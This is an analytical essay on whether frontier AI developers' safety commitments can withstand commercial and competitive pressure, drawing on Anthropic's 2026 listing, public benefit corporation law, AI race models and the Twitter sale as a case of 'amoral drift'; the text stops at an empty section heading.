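# Whether good intentions among AI developers can withstand commercial and competitive incentives

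## The question, the pressures and the safeguards

Frontier developers are companies whose AI models are among the most capable of their time. Several of them began with a promise to put the benefit of humanity above profit. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and made responsible AI development part of its legal purpose. According to the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita, DeepMind's owners sold the laboratory to Google in 2014 on the condition that an independent ethics board would oversee its most ambitious work. All of these companies now spend enormous sums and have close rivals, and people disagree about whether they can keep their promises under these conditions.

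Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, describes how the problem might look on an ordinary working day. A company has promised customers a new model and reserved the computing capacity to run it. The safety team asks for more testing, the sales team wants the release, and the finance chief sees a shortfall coming in the quarter's results. All of them supported responsible AI when it was only a mission statement. The outcome could depend on the chief executive's convictions, a written rule, a board that can insist on the delay, how much cash the company has, or the news that a rival plans to launch next week.

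### Commercial and competitive pressure

Commercial pressure comes from the people a company owes money to and the people who expect to make money from it. A frontier developer's biggest bill is for computing. *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). At that rate it would take in $68 billion in a year, slightly less than the obligations coming due. Anthropic therefore has to keep growing to pay for what it has already ordered, and its customers can leave at any time, as *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in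 compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out.

A delayed launch need not ruin the company. Anthropic had $131 billion in cash on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus. Its operating costs in the third quarter were about $17.6 billion, so three months without revenue would have used up less than a seventh of that cash. But shareholders can put pressure on the company long before it is close to bankruptcy. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, offering 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in total. That day its market value fell from $2.01 trillion shortly before noon to roughly $1.75 trillion by the close (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Shareholders will notice a missed target when the company's value can move by a quarter of a trillion dollars in an afternoon.

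OpenAI had a harder autumn. Its annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below what the company had hoped for. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, attributes the stall largely to the poor reception of the GPT-6.2 model. OpenAI responded that its advertising business is growing fast and that it sees new opportunities in cybersecurity. It is also preparing its own stock market listing, which makes it awkward to tell investors that the next product will be late.

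*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, takes the term "amoral drift" from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. It describes the tendency of a company with a social purpose to shift towards profit because those who pursue profit are rewarded with money and control. The chapter argues that shareholders are a less dangerous source of this pressure than "superstakeholders", its term for employees and computing suppliers who hold stakes in the company's future profits. An ordinary investor can complain or sell, but skilled researchers can quit and a supplier can cut off the company's computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an interviewer that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyze the company's work.

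Competitive pressure comes from rivals who may release first. A developer fears losing its place at the front, along with the researchers, customers and influence over the technology that go with it. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, gives an example in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have trained their models to refuse dangerous requests, but they now compete with freely available Chinese models that will probably answer anything, and Kreps asks whether the American companies will start to rethink their guardrails. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. He also takes it to mean that Anthropic is unwilling to slow down unless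 the rest of the industry does. A race dynamic is a situation in which each developer takes more risk than it would choose alone, for fear that a rival will get ahead.

Commercial and competitive pressures usually occur together. A company with a weak model loses both its lead and its revenue, as OpenAI found. But the two pressures need different remedies. A monopolist with heavy debts would face commercial pressure but no competitive pressure, so an agreement among rivals to slow down would not help it. A charity with unlimited donations would have no investors to satisfy, but it could still rush a release to stay ahead of a less careful rival. Shielding a board from shareholders would do little to prevent that.

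### From good intentions to written rules

A safeguard is anything meant to keep a company to its stated purpose. The safeguards frontier developers use differ mainly in who, if anyone, can enforce them.

Founders' intentions can matter a great deal where founders keep control, but nobody can enforce them. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, according to the prospectus for its listing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). They have also committed to give away 80 percent of their wealth. The law professor Ann Lipton, quoted in Tangermann's *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (2026), says that one either trusts the founders and the company's trustees to weigh society's interests properly or doesn't.

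Culture, the shared sense of what people at a company do and don't do, can shape the many small choices that never come before a board. It can also go wrong without anyone noticing. Kreps describes a Silicon Valley bubble in which people really believe that their work is for the good of humanity, and she doubts that someone immersed in it would ask the right questions about what counts as a public benefit.

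Companies state their intentions in mission statements. Google featured its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 listing, but the words had no legal force. Even a purpose in a company's founding documents can leave its directors a lot of discretion. In 2024 Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, sued it, accusing it of abandoning its mission. Tallarita observes that the commitment Musk relied on, to develop the technology for the public benefit "when applicable", leaves the board to decide when it applies. Companies can also reword their purpose. Anthropic's 2021 charter, which Willison (2026) quotes, spoke of the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while the current one speaks of humanity's long-term benefit. The change is probably harmless, but a board could not tell from either wording whether to delay a launch.

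Nonprofit control goes further, because a nonprofit has no shareholders and its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose. OpenAI relied on this arrangement in its early years. But enforcement is weak, because usually only the directors themselves and the state attorney general can sue over a breach. Tallarita thinks attorneys general are too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits closely.

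### Public benefit corporations

OpenAI and Anthropic are now both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where the *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter of the state code requires the board to balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific public benefit named in its charter.

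The statute assigns no weights to these interests, and its test for whether directors have done their duty is lenient. A decision passes if it is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest. If a director has no conflict, a failure to balance the interests does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the charter provides for that. This rule makes it easier for a company to protect its directors from paying damages.

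Suppose the board in Sharma's example listens to the safety team, reads the test results and launches anyway. A court would very likely leave that decision alone, because the board informed itself and a sensible person might have made the same choice. The court would very likely also defer to a board that chose the delay and missed its quarterly target.

So the law mostly permits, rather than requires, directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) to weigh things other than shareholder value. In Ortutay's article, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrates this with Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong owner for a public forum, Gadinis says, refusing his offer would have breached their duties because the price was so far above their advisers' valuation. The directors of a PBC could have weighed other things. The gain is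 smaller for everyday decisions. Critics in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* call the form nearly redundant, because courts already defer to the business judgment of directors in ordinary companies. That seems to understate its value a little. Hart and Zingales find that boards often believe they have a duty to maximize shareholder value, whatever the courts would actually require, and PBC status at least removes that excuse.

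Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they must hold at least 2 percent of the outstanding shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At a valuation of $1.75 trillion, 2 percent of Anthropic is worth $35 billion. Two million dollars, at the first day's closing price of $97.17, buys about 20,600 shares, or roughly one millionth of the company. The listing therefore gave many more people the right to take Anthropic's directors to court, though it also exposed the company to quarterly expectations. A safety charity with $2 million to spare could buy enough shares to sue, but its case would face the lenient test. Most of the other shareholders who qualify bought their shares to make money and have little reason to object that the company puts too much weight on profit.

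The public cannot sue on this ground. Under Delaware law, directors owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. Someone injured by a product may still have a claim under ordinary liability law, but cannot ask a court to hold the directors to the mission. The public may not even learn how well the company is pursuing its mission. A PBC must report on its progress at least every two years, but only to its stockholders, and against objectives and standards that its own board has chosen. The company can promise more in its charter, including publication and an outside audit, but the statute does not require it to.

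### Trustees and safety policies

Because directors keep so much discretion, much depends on who they are. Tallarita reaches this conclusion by ruling out contracts, which could forbid particular deals but cannot specify which chief executive to hire, when to fire one, or how to balance safety against revenue in an unforeseen situation. Anthropic's answer is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees that elects part of the company's board. A trust of this kind only shifts the problem, because someone then has to hold the trustees to their task.

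A written safety policy sets out in advance which tests a model must undergo, which results should stop a release, and who decides. Anthropic calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Under the current text, Sharma explains, the chief executive and a designated officer have the final word on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the trust must also approve when the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that other companies' systems already pose similar risks. Such policies are weak because the company that writes them can rewrite them. Sharma suggests checking whether someone has clear authority to impose a pause, whether the company has set aside the money to get through one, and whether managers who go around the rules face any consequences. He also suggests that finance chiefs model a 90-day delay before the board approves a launch. If the exercise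 shows that a delay would cause a financial crisis, the company has in effect already decided to launch.

### Sincerity and its limits

Arguments about these companies often mix three separate questions: whether a company's founders meant what they said, whether the people who now make its decisions still hold those intentions, and whether the intentions change what the company does.

Sincerity is the hardest thing for outsiders to judge. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Companies rarely write this about their own products, and the warning fits what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said for years. But companies that sell shares have legal reasons to disclose every serious risk they can think of, so the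 warning also protects Anthropic. Mowshowitz thinks the same prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If careful readers can interpret the prospectus so differently, it will not settle what anyone's motives are.

Sincere intentions can still disappear from a company. Founders leave, investors ask for board seats, and new managers arrive who never made the original promise. The people who made it can also change their minds, and a large shareholding gives them a reason to. By Tallarita's standard, a credible commitment should still bind when the original decision makers have left or changed their minds.

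Good intentions may survive these pressures without changing what a company does. A chief executive who sincerely fears the technology may still release a risky model, reasoning that a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead. A company run by cynics may also behave well because a regulator, a contract or a powerful customer leaves it no choice. Tallarita would rather depend on such self-interest than on trust in anyone's character. I think he is right that outsiders can check only decisions.

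### A yardstick for the cases

For Kreps, the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". That idea suggests four verdicts on a safeguard, which Sharma's delayed launch can illustrate. A safeguard *held* if it changed a decision and the company took a real loss as a result, as when the safety team got its delay because of the safeguard and the company missed its target. It was *revised* if the company rewrote the promise before it had to take the loss, for example by dropping the required tests in spring, ahead of an autumn launch. It was *overridden* if it was in force and someone ignored or defeated it, for example by launching without the tests or removing the directors who objected. Otherwise it is *untested*. The loss can be revenue, an investor, a large customer, key staff or a lead over rivals. Its size should be judged relative to the company, since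 giving up $100 million is a bigger loss for a start-up than for a company with $131 billion in the bank.

Good behaviour that costs a company little is weak evidence that it cares about safety, because a company that only wants to look careful would behave the same way. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be committed to safety or not. If publishing a safety report pleases customers and costs almost nothing, perhaps 95 percent of committed companies and 90 percent of uncommitted ones will do it. Seeing a report should then raise the observer's confidence that the company is committed from 50 percent to only about 51 percent (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90)). If 60 percent of committed companies but only 10 percent of uncommitted ones would hold back a profitable model over a safety concern, seeing a company do that should raise the observer's confidence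 from 50 percent to about 86 percent.

Even decisions that cost a company money should be interpreted with some care. A company may hold back a model partly because it lacks the computing capacity to serve it, and announce only the safety reason. A revision may be an honest correction of a rule that didn't work, but a company that expects a rule to cost it a lot of money also has an obvious motive to revise it early. Some safeguards may also work without producing a decision that outsiders can examine. If everyone at a company knows that the board would refuse a reckless launch, nobody proposes one.

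## How competition can push well-meaning developers to take risks

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of the race dynamic, and economists working on AI races still refer to it.

### A race among teams that all fear disaster

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

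Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who builds the AI as long as it is safe. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

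When two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by D, the follower can overtake by choosing a safety level just below s − D, where s is the leader's safety level. The follower's expected payoff is then about s − D, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. It does better by overtaking when s − D > s(1 − e), or equivalently when s > D/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of D/e, or 1 if D/e is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

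Suppose D is 0.2 and e is 0.5. If the leader takes every precaution, the follower will overtake it, because an 80 percent chance of its own success is worth 0.8 to the follower, while its rival's certain success is worth only 0.5. The leader will respond by cutting its own precautions, and the two will keep cutting until the leader's safety level reaches 0.4. At that point the follower can expect 0.2 whether it overtakes or not, so it has no reason to cut further. The leader wins, with a 60 percent chance of disaster. If e is 0.2 instead, D/e is 1, and the leader can take every precaution and still win, with no chance of disaster.

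The dangerous race leaves both teams worse off. If both had taken every precaution, the same team would have won, and the leader's expected payoff would have been 1 instead of 0.4 and the follower's 0.5 instead of 0.2.

The teams in these two examples fear disaster equally and differ only in how much they mind losing to each other, so goodwill between rivals matters as well as care about safety. A sense of mission could increase the risk, because a team that expects its rivals to misuse a perfectly controllable AI has a high e, even if its motives are public-spirited.

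To see how the danger varies, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and some maximum. A higher maximum means that skill counts for more and cutting corners for less, which always lowers the risk. With a maximum of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
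|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous, and having more teams usually does too. But more teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race. More surprisingly, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks.

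### What the model leaves out

Real AI development differs from a single race with one prize. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that companies that enter a market late often do better than the pioneers, because they can learn from the pioneers' research and mistakes. AI development may also have no finish line, in which case a company that comes second this year can try again next year. Both points weaken the incentive to cut corners but don't remove it, because a company in an endless race still wants to stay ahead, especially when its rivals are close.

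Safety work doesn't always slow developers down. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) counts reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, as safety research that also made models more commercially valuable. Companies will do this kind of work without being pushed to. The trade-off between safety and speed applies better to work such as an extra month of testing, which delays a release and may add nothing customers would notice.

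Drug companies also gain from getting to market early, but Askell and colleagues argue that they don't race to the bottom on safety because regulators, courts and customers have made established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. They doubt that these forces are as strong in AI. Buyers can't easily tell how safe a model is, and waiting to learn from accidents is a poor plan if an accident could be irreversible. Many of the people an AI system could harm are not its customers. A company also can't pay more in damages than it has, so it may give too little weight to the largest disasters. The pressure in the 2013 model is therefore strongest for catastrophic risks, which frontier developers' safety policies are meant to address.

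Askell and colleagues identify five things that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety: confidence that the others will cooperate, a large benefit if everyone does, a small loss from being careful alone, a small gain from being careless while others are careful, and a large loss if everyone is careless. To illustrate with invented payoffs, suppose a company gets 3 if it and its rival are both careful, 1 if neither is, 0 if it alone is careful, and 2 if it alone is careless. It should be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to be careful. If loyal customers raised the payoff for being careful alone from 0 to 0.5, that threshold would fall to about 33 percent. But if the payoff for being careless alone were 4 instead of 2, the company would do better by being careless, however likely its rival was to be careful.

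### Whether one company can afford to slow down

The last of these cases is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the term to frontier developers and reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition citing "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no company can slow down alone.

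*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues instead that the race becomes a "stag hunt" once the danger is high enough. In a stag hunt, as in the first set of payoffs above, each side prefers to be careful if it trusts the other to be. Suppose a developer could build a superintelligent AI while its rival held off. The developer would gain W if the AI behaved well and lose L if it caused a catastrophe. If the probability of catastrophe is q, building is worth (1 − q)W − qL and holding off is worth 0, so holding off is better whenever q is above W/(W + L). A developer that considers catastrophe nine times as bad as victory is good should therefore hold off at any risk above 10 percent, provided it can trust its rival to do the same. The post notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more.

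The calculation depends on how much a developer thinks it would gain by winning, and the gain need not be money. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. Someone who expects AI to cure most major diseases within a decade has a humane reason to hurry as well as a commercial one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises a different objection to the prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of work, makes opponents more likely to race, so even a selfish competitor may lose by it.

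In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop while knowledge about safety advances at its own steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high, constant racing is not an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down even if its rival never did. In between, both racing and restraint are equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what the firms expect of each other.

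One of their numerical examples falls in this middle range. Two firms start level with each other and with safety knowledge. If both then advance only as fast as safety knowledge does, each earns 0.40 per unit of current profit. If both race, each earns 0.345. A leader that slows down for a while against a rival that never does earns 0.340, about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. The loss here is small, but a firm that cares only about profit would not slow down alone.

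Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different conclusion about information. If firms can hide their progress until they release a product, a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival finds out, so the threat of retaliation deters cheating much less. Outside evaluators who can see unreleased AI models would therefore help. In the 2013 model, teams choose only once and can't retaliate, so they use information only to decide how much risk to take. Frontier developers release one AI model after another and respond to each other's releases, so the 2026 model seems the better guide on this point.

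*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a bleaker result. In its model, firms in a large enough market keep racing even when the expected payoff from achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that drops out would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. This could help explain why executives warn about AI while spending billions on it. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may support industry-wide rules simply because the rules would relieve the pressure on them. A firm's call for regulation is therefore weak evidence of good intentions, though the regulation itself may still be good.

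These three economists also find that if one firm can convincingly commit to caution, its rivals should slow down too. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about such commitments. He models the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his model, three competing labs get through this period in 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If they all follow a common rule on how much computing power goes into research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 percent. When only one lab adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only part of the way, and most of the benefit is lost.

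Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a published scenario, then set the strength of competition so that the labs in his model would race at that speed. His figures therefore suggest how much a common rule could improve on individual restraint if the race were that dangerous, but they can't show how dangerous the real race is. His model also leaves out companies competing for customers on safety, which could make a careful company's example more persuasive.

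*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence from human behaviour as well. Participants tended to choose unsafe development more when they were behind, and based their choices on what their opponent had just done. They were playing a game with no lives at stake, not running a company, but the results fit the idea that a developer's caution depends partly on its position in the race, and a developer can't know in advance how it will behave when it falls behind.

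### How careful companies can lose ground

Competition can make an industry less careful even if no company changes its ways. A company that spends longer on testing earns less, and may lose researchers and influence to faster rivals. In a hypothetical case, a careful company and a careless one start at the same size, but the careful one grows by 50 percent a year and the careless one by 100 percent. After five years, the careful company would have only about 19 percent of their combined business, even if its founders were as sincere as ever.

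A single careless developer could be dangerous even if the others are careful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that "those prepared to throw safety out the window" may reach superintelligence first. It cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed concerns about safety. Few of those programmes can have had the money to compete with the leading developers, so the number overstates the danger from outsiders. But even developers who mean well are likely to disagree about what is safe, and the one with the most relaxed view has an advantage.

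Carelessness can also be bad for business. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which successful strategies spread. Safe developers pay extra costs and move more slowly, while unsafe ones risk a setback that wipes out their own gains. If such setbacks are common enough, careful developers can come out ahead. But this works only for accidents that hurt the company responsible and not its competitors. A catastrophe that hits everyone gives careful companies no advantage, and it comes too late for anyone to learn from it.

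Anthropic's success counts against the simplest version of the selection argument, that competition weeds out careful developers. Karpf (2026), a critic of the company, observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that it is currently winning the AI race, although it talks about safety more than its rivals do. So a reputation for care doesn't doom a developer. Anthropic's critics reply that it succeeded by becoming less careful, and they point to the promise to pause that it made in 2023 and dropped in 2026. Because a company might survive by becoming less careful, testing the selection argument would require comparing what the surviving companies do now with what they did when they were small.

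### The case for joining the race

Anthropic has long argued that people who fear AI should build it. According to *Core views on AI safety*, some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models, so researchers who stayed far behind the frontier would be studying the wrong systems. The company acknowledged that its own research might speed up the arrival of dangerous technology. It said it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research rather than releasing it, and that it began to release Claude only when the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

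Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that if many companies and countries can build powerful AI, much depends on how they test their models, how well they can look inside them, and whether they are willing to hold them back. A careful developer that stays out leaves those choices to others. If it joins and succeeds, it can start what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. Its success would show that care and profit are compatible, and customers, employees and lawmakers could then demand the same care from its rivals.

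A company can study dangerous behaviour in a model that is a few months behind the best, but it may need to be at the front to set an example that rivals feel they must follow. Amodei now says that the race to the top works far better from the front. Nathan Calvin, who scrutinizes AI companies on behalf of AI safety, has criticized Anthropic for commenting that "you can't do safety from second place". If Anthropic believes that, its enmity is high in the terms of the 2013 model, and it has a strong reason to race whenever a rival gets close.

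*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's reply to Calvin, in which Amodei lists safety decisions that cost Anthropic money. They include strict safeguards against the misuse of its models for biological weapons, a delay to its Mythos model, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial, but thinks other considerations forced several of the decisions. Most of the list shows that Anthropic was willing to lose money for the sake of caution, but the race to the top also needs rivals to follow. The clearest example of getting rivals to follow is Anthropic's support for SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI, because a law binds them too.

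### Whether each new entrant speeds up the race

A company that joins a race to make it safer also adds another competitor. Soon after Anthropic published its core views, a reader in the forum discussion *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* granted that the money for safety research had to come from somewhere, but thought the result looked like "an accelerated race". Critics are now harsher. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories include Oliver Hart, one of the economists behind the idea of amoral drift, accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control.

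The argument that others will build AI anyway also gets weaker each time someone acts on it. Every developer that joins the race for this reason becomes one of the "others" for the next developer, and the race can fill with companies that would all have preferred to move more slowly.

The models mostly support the critics on this point. In the 2013 model, when teams know nothing about capabilities, the risk depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity. If a third team joins two others, the risk stays the same only if its arrival lowers everyone's enmity by a third. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed. Their result fits Anthropic's origins rather well, since its founders came from OpenAI and turned one team into two.

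But these models treat every team as equally careful, and none of them accounts for one company's safety research helping the others. That omission matters a great deal to the case for joining, because an entrant whose discoveries made every company's AI safer could do more good than harm, even if it sped up the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress on safety makes restraint easier to sustain, although it never rules out a race.

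The critics would have a strong case if rivals brought their launches forward or ordered more computing power in response to Anthropic's releases. The best evidence of this would be rivals' internal documents from before and after a release. The race to the top would be real if rivals copied a burdensome safety practice that no law or customer required, and kept it even when it delayed a profitable product. Anthropic's effect on the race also depends on what its staff and investors would have done otherwise. Researchers who would have left the field add to the race by joining Anthropic, while those who would have stayed at OpenAI mostly move the work from one company to another.

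Even a successful race to the top might not be enough. In Gan's model, if every lab raised the share of its computing power that it spends on safety from 5 to 25 percent but kept racing, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. Under a common rule on speed, it would be 4 percent. Amodei made a similar argument in September 2026, writing that investing in preventing risks was no longer enough and that developers also had to slow the growth of their models' capabilities.

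## How mission-led companies have fared in other industries

A company can lose its purpose even without pressure from competitors. Its owners can sell it to someone who doesn't share that purpose, or its directors can abandon the purpose to protect themselves from such a buyer. Other industries have a longer record of this than AI does, and economists explain it as "amoral drift".

### How amoral drift works

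*Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) gives the example of a company that can earn $100 without harming anyone or $150 by polluting. The pollution does $60 of damage to people outside the company, which leaves society $10 worse off. Many shareholders care about such damage to some degree. Those who value a dollar of damage to others at more than five-sixths of a dollar of their own would vote to stay clean, because to them the damage outweighs the $50 of extra profit.

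Suppose the company is clean, so its shares are worth $100 in total, and a buyer who cares only about money offers $120 for them. The buyer plans to pollute, and announces that after winning a majority it will force out the remaining shareholders at a price that values the whole company at $110. Each shareholder owns too little to affect the outcome. If the bid succeeds, those who sold get the better price. If it fails, they still get the buyer's money and can buy their shares back for less. So everyone sells, including people who would have voted against pollution, and the buyer makes $30.

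A buyer who wanted to clean up a polluting company would have to pay at least $150 for it, but it would be worth only $100 once clean. Everyone who wanted the company cleaned up would prefer someone else to bear that loss, so takeovers push companies only towards polluting. A board that expects a takeover may start polluting first, so that a bidder has nothing to gain.

The argument assumes that people feel responsible only for outcomes they personally decide. Hart and Zingales cite a field experiment in which 10 to 25 percent of households didn't answer the door when they knew a fundraiser might be calling, so people seem to avoid moral choices when they can. But shareholders who considered what would happen if everyone sold might refuse the offer, and the bid could fail.

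American law has also made the crude version of this takeover rare. Delaware courts make it hard to force out the last shareholders at a much lower price. Boards can adopt a "poison pill", a defence that in practice requires a bidder to win a shareholder vote, so those who dislike the bidder's plans can vote no. Hart and Zingales accept that the drift may have weakened, but they think the mistaken belief in a duty to maximize shareholder value keeps it going.

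In *The New Corporate Governance*, Hart and Zingales (2022) trace the belief that companies must put shareholders' profit first to the courts. In 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled against Henry Ford, who wanted to provide every American with a car, holding that a business exists primarily for its stockholders' profit. In 2010 a Delaware court held that the directors of the classified ads website Craigslist could not run it for purely philanthropic ends after accepting eBay as a shareholder. Directors can usually get around such rulings by saying that a generous decision will pay off in the long run. But when they don't believe this, they have to lie, and shareholders never get to discuss what the company is giving up.

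### The sale of Twitter

Elon Musk began buying Twitter shares in January 2022 and offered to buy the whole company in April. The board adopted a poison pill that would have let it block him. After he showed that he could pay, the board negotiated with him and agreed on April 25 to sell.

Bebchuk, Kastiel and Toniolo (2023), in *How Twitter Pushed Stakeholders under the Bus*, examined whose interests Twitter's directors bargained for when they sold the company to Elon Musk. Musk paid $54.20 a share, about 38 percent more than the price before news of the deal, so the other shareholders gained about $10.3 billion. The four top executives received about $215 million from the sale, and the outside directors received about $93 million, most of it going to one director.

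Twitter had told employees on its careers page "no worries, we got you", but the sale agreement offered nothing to those who might lose their jobs and barred the company from promising them anything before the sale closed. The directors also didn't ask Musk, even informally, to keep the company's rules on hateful conduct and elections. He took over on October 27 and laid off about half of the 7,500 employees a week later. After four months, about 1,800 were left. Bebchuk and colleagues calculate that paying $50,000 to each of the first 3,700 people dismissed would have cost $185 million, or 1.8 percent of what the shareholders gained.

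Musk doesn't match the theory's buyer who cares only about money, since he talked about free speech and later tried to back out of buying Twitter when technology shares fell. The sellers fit the theory better because, by the standard in the first section, they overrode the company's stated values when offered a high enough price.

Legal scholars disagree about whether the directors had a choice. Gadinis, the Berkeley professor whom Ortutay interviewed, thinks that refusing would have breached their duties. Jeffrey Gordon of Columbia argues the opposite in *The Twitter Board Bears Personal Responsibility for a Bad Outcome*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. He writes that a Delaware board may refuse any offer and must seek the highest price only once it has put the company up for sale. Only a third of Twitter's directors came up for election each year, so Musk could not have won control of the board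 before 2024. Gordon also cites a 1989 ruling that let the publisher Time turn down a much higher bid from Paramount in favour of a merger with Warner, partly to protect its magazines' editorial independence. Gordon's reading, which Bebchuk and colleagues share, seems stronger. If it is right, the law did not force Twitter's directors to give up the mission.

The directors still had reasons to find refusal difficult. Musk's offer had a clear dollar value, and they had no comparable figure for the value of a well-run public forum. They also gained personally from the sale and would not have to live with the results. Shareholders were unlikely to stop them. Hart told the economics site ProMarket that a typical small investor stood to make only a few cents from the premium and might well have given that up to keep Musk out. But large funds such as Vanguard and BlackRock cast most of the votes,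 and they believe they must vote for the option that makes the most money.

Suren Gomtsian, a law professor at Leeds, objects in Board Agenda's *Threat to stakeholder governance from Twitter sale overstated* (2023) that a takeover is no evidence of whether mission statements work in normal times. That is a fair objection, but the Twitter sale was typical of how directors handle sales. Bebchuk and colleagues cite two earlier studies, which two of them wrote with Tallarita. One covered more than 100 companies bought between 2000 and 2019, and the other more than 120 bought in the first two years of the pandemic. In both, directors generally ignored the interests of employees and other stakeholders when they negotiated. The first study is stronger evidence because it looked only at companies in states whose laws expressly let directors consider those interests.

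Petrucci and Subramanian (2024) call this behaviour "stakeholder amnesia" and want boards to act differently. Bebchuk and colleagues think this is unrealistic as long as directors' rewards depend on the share price.

### What a PBC board could have done

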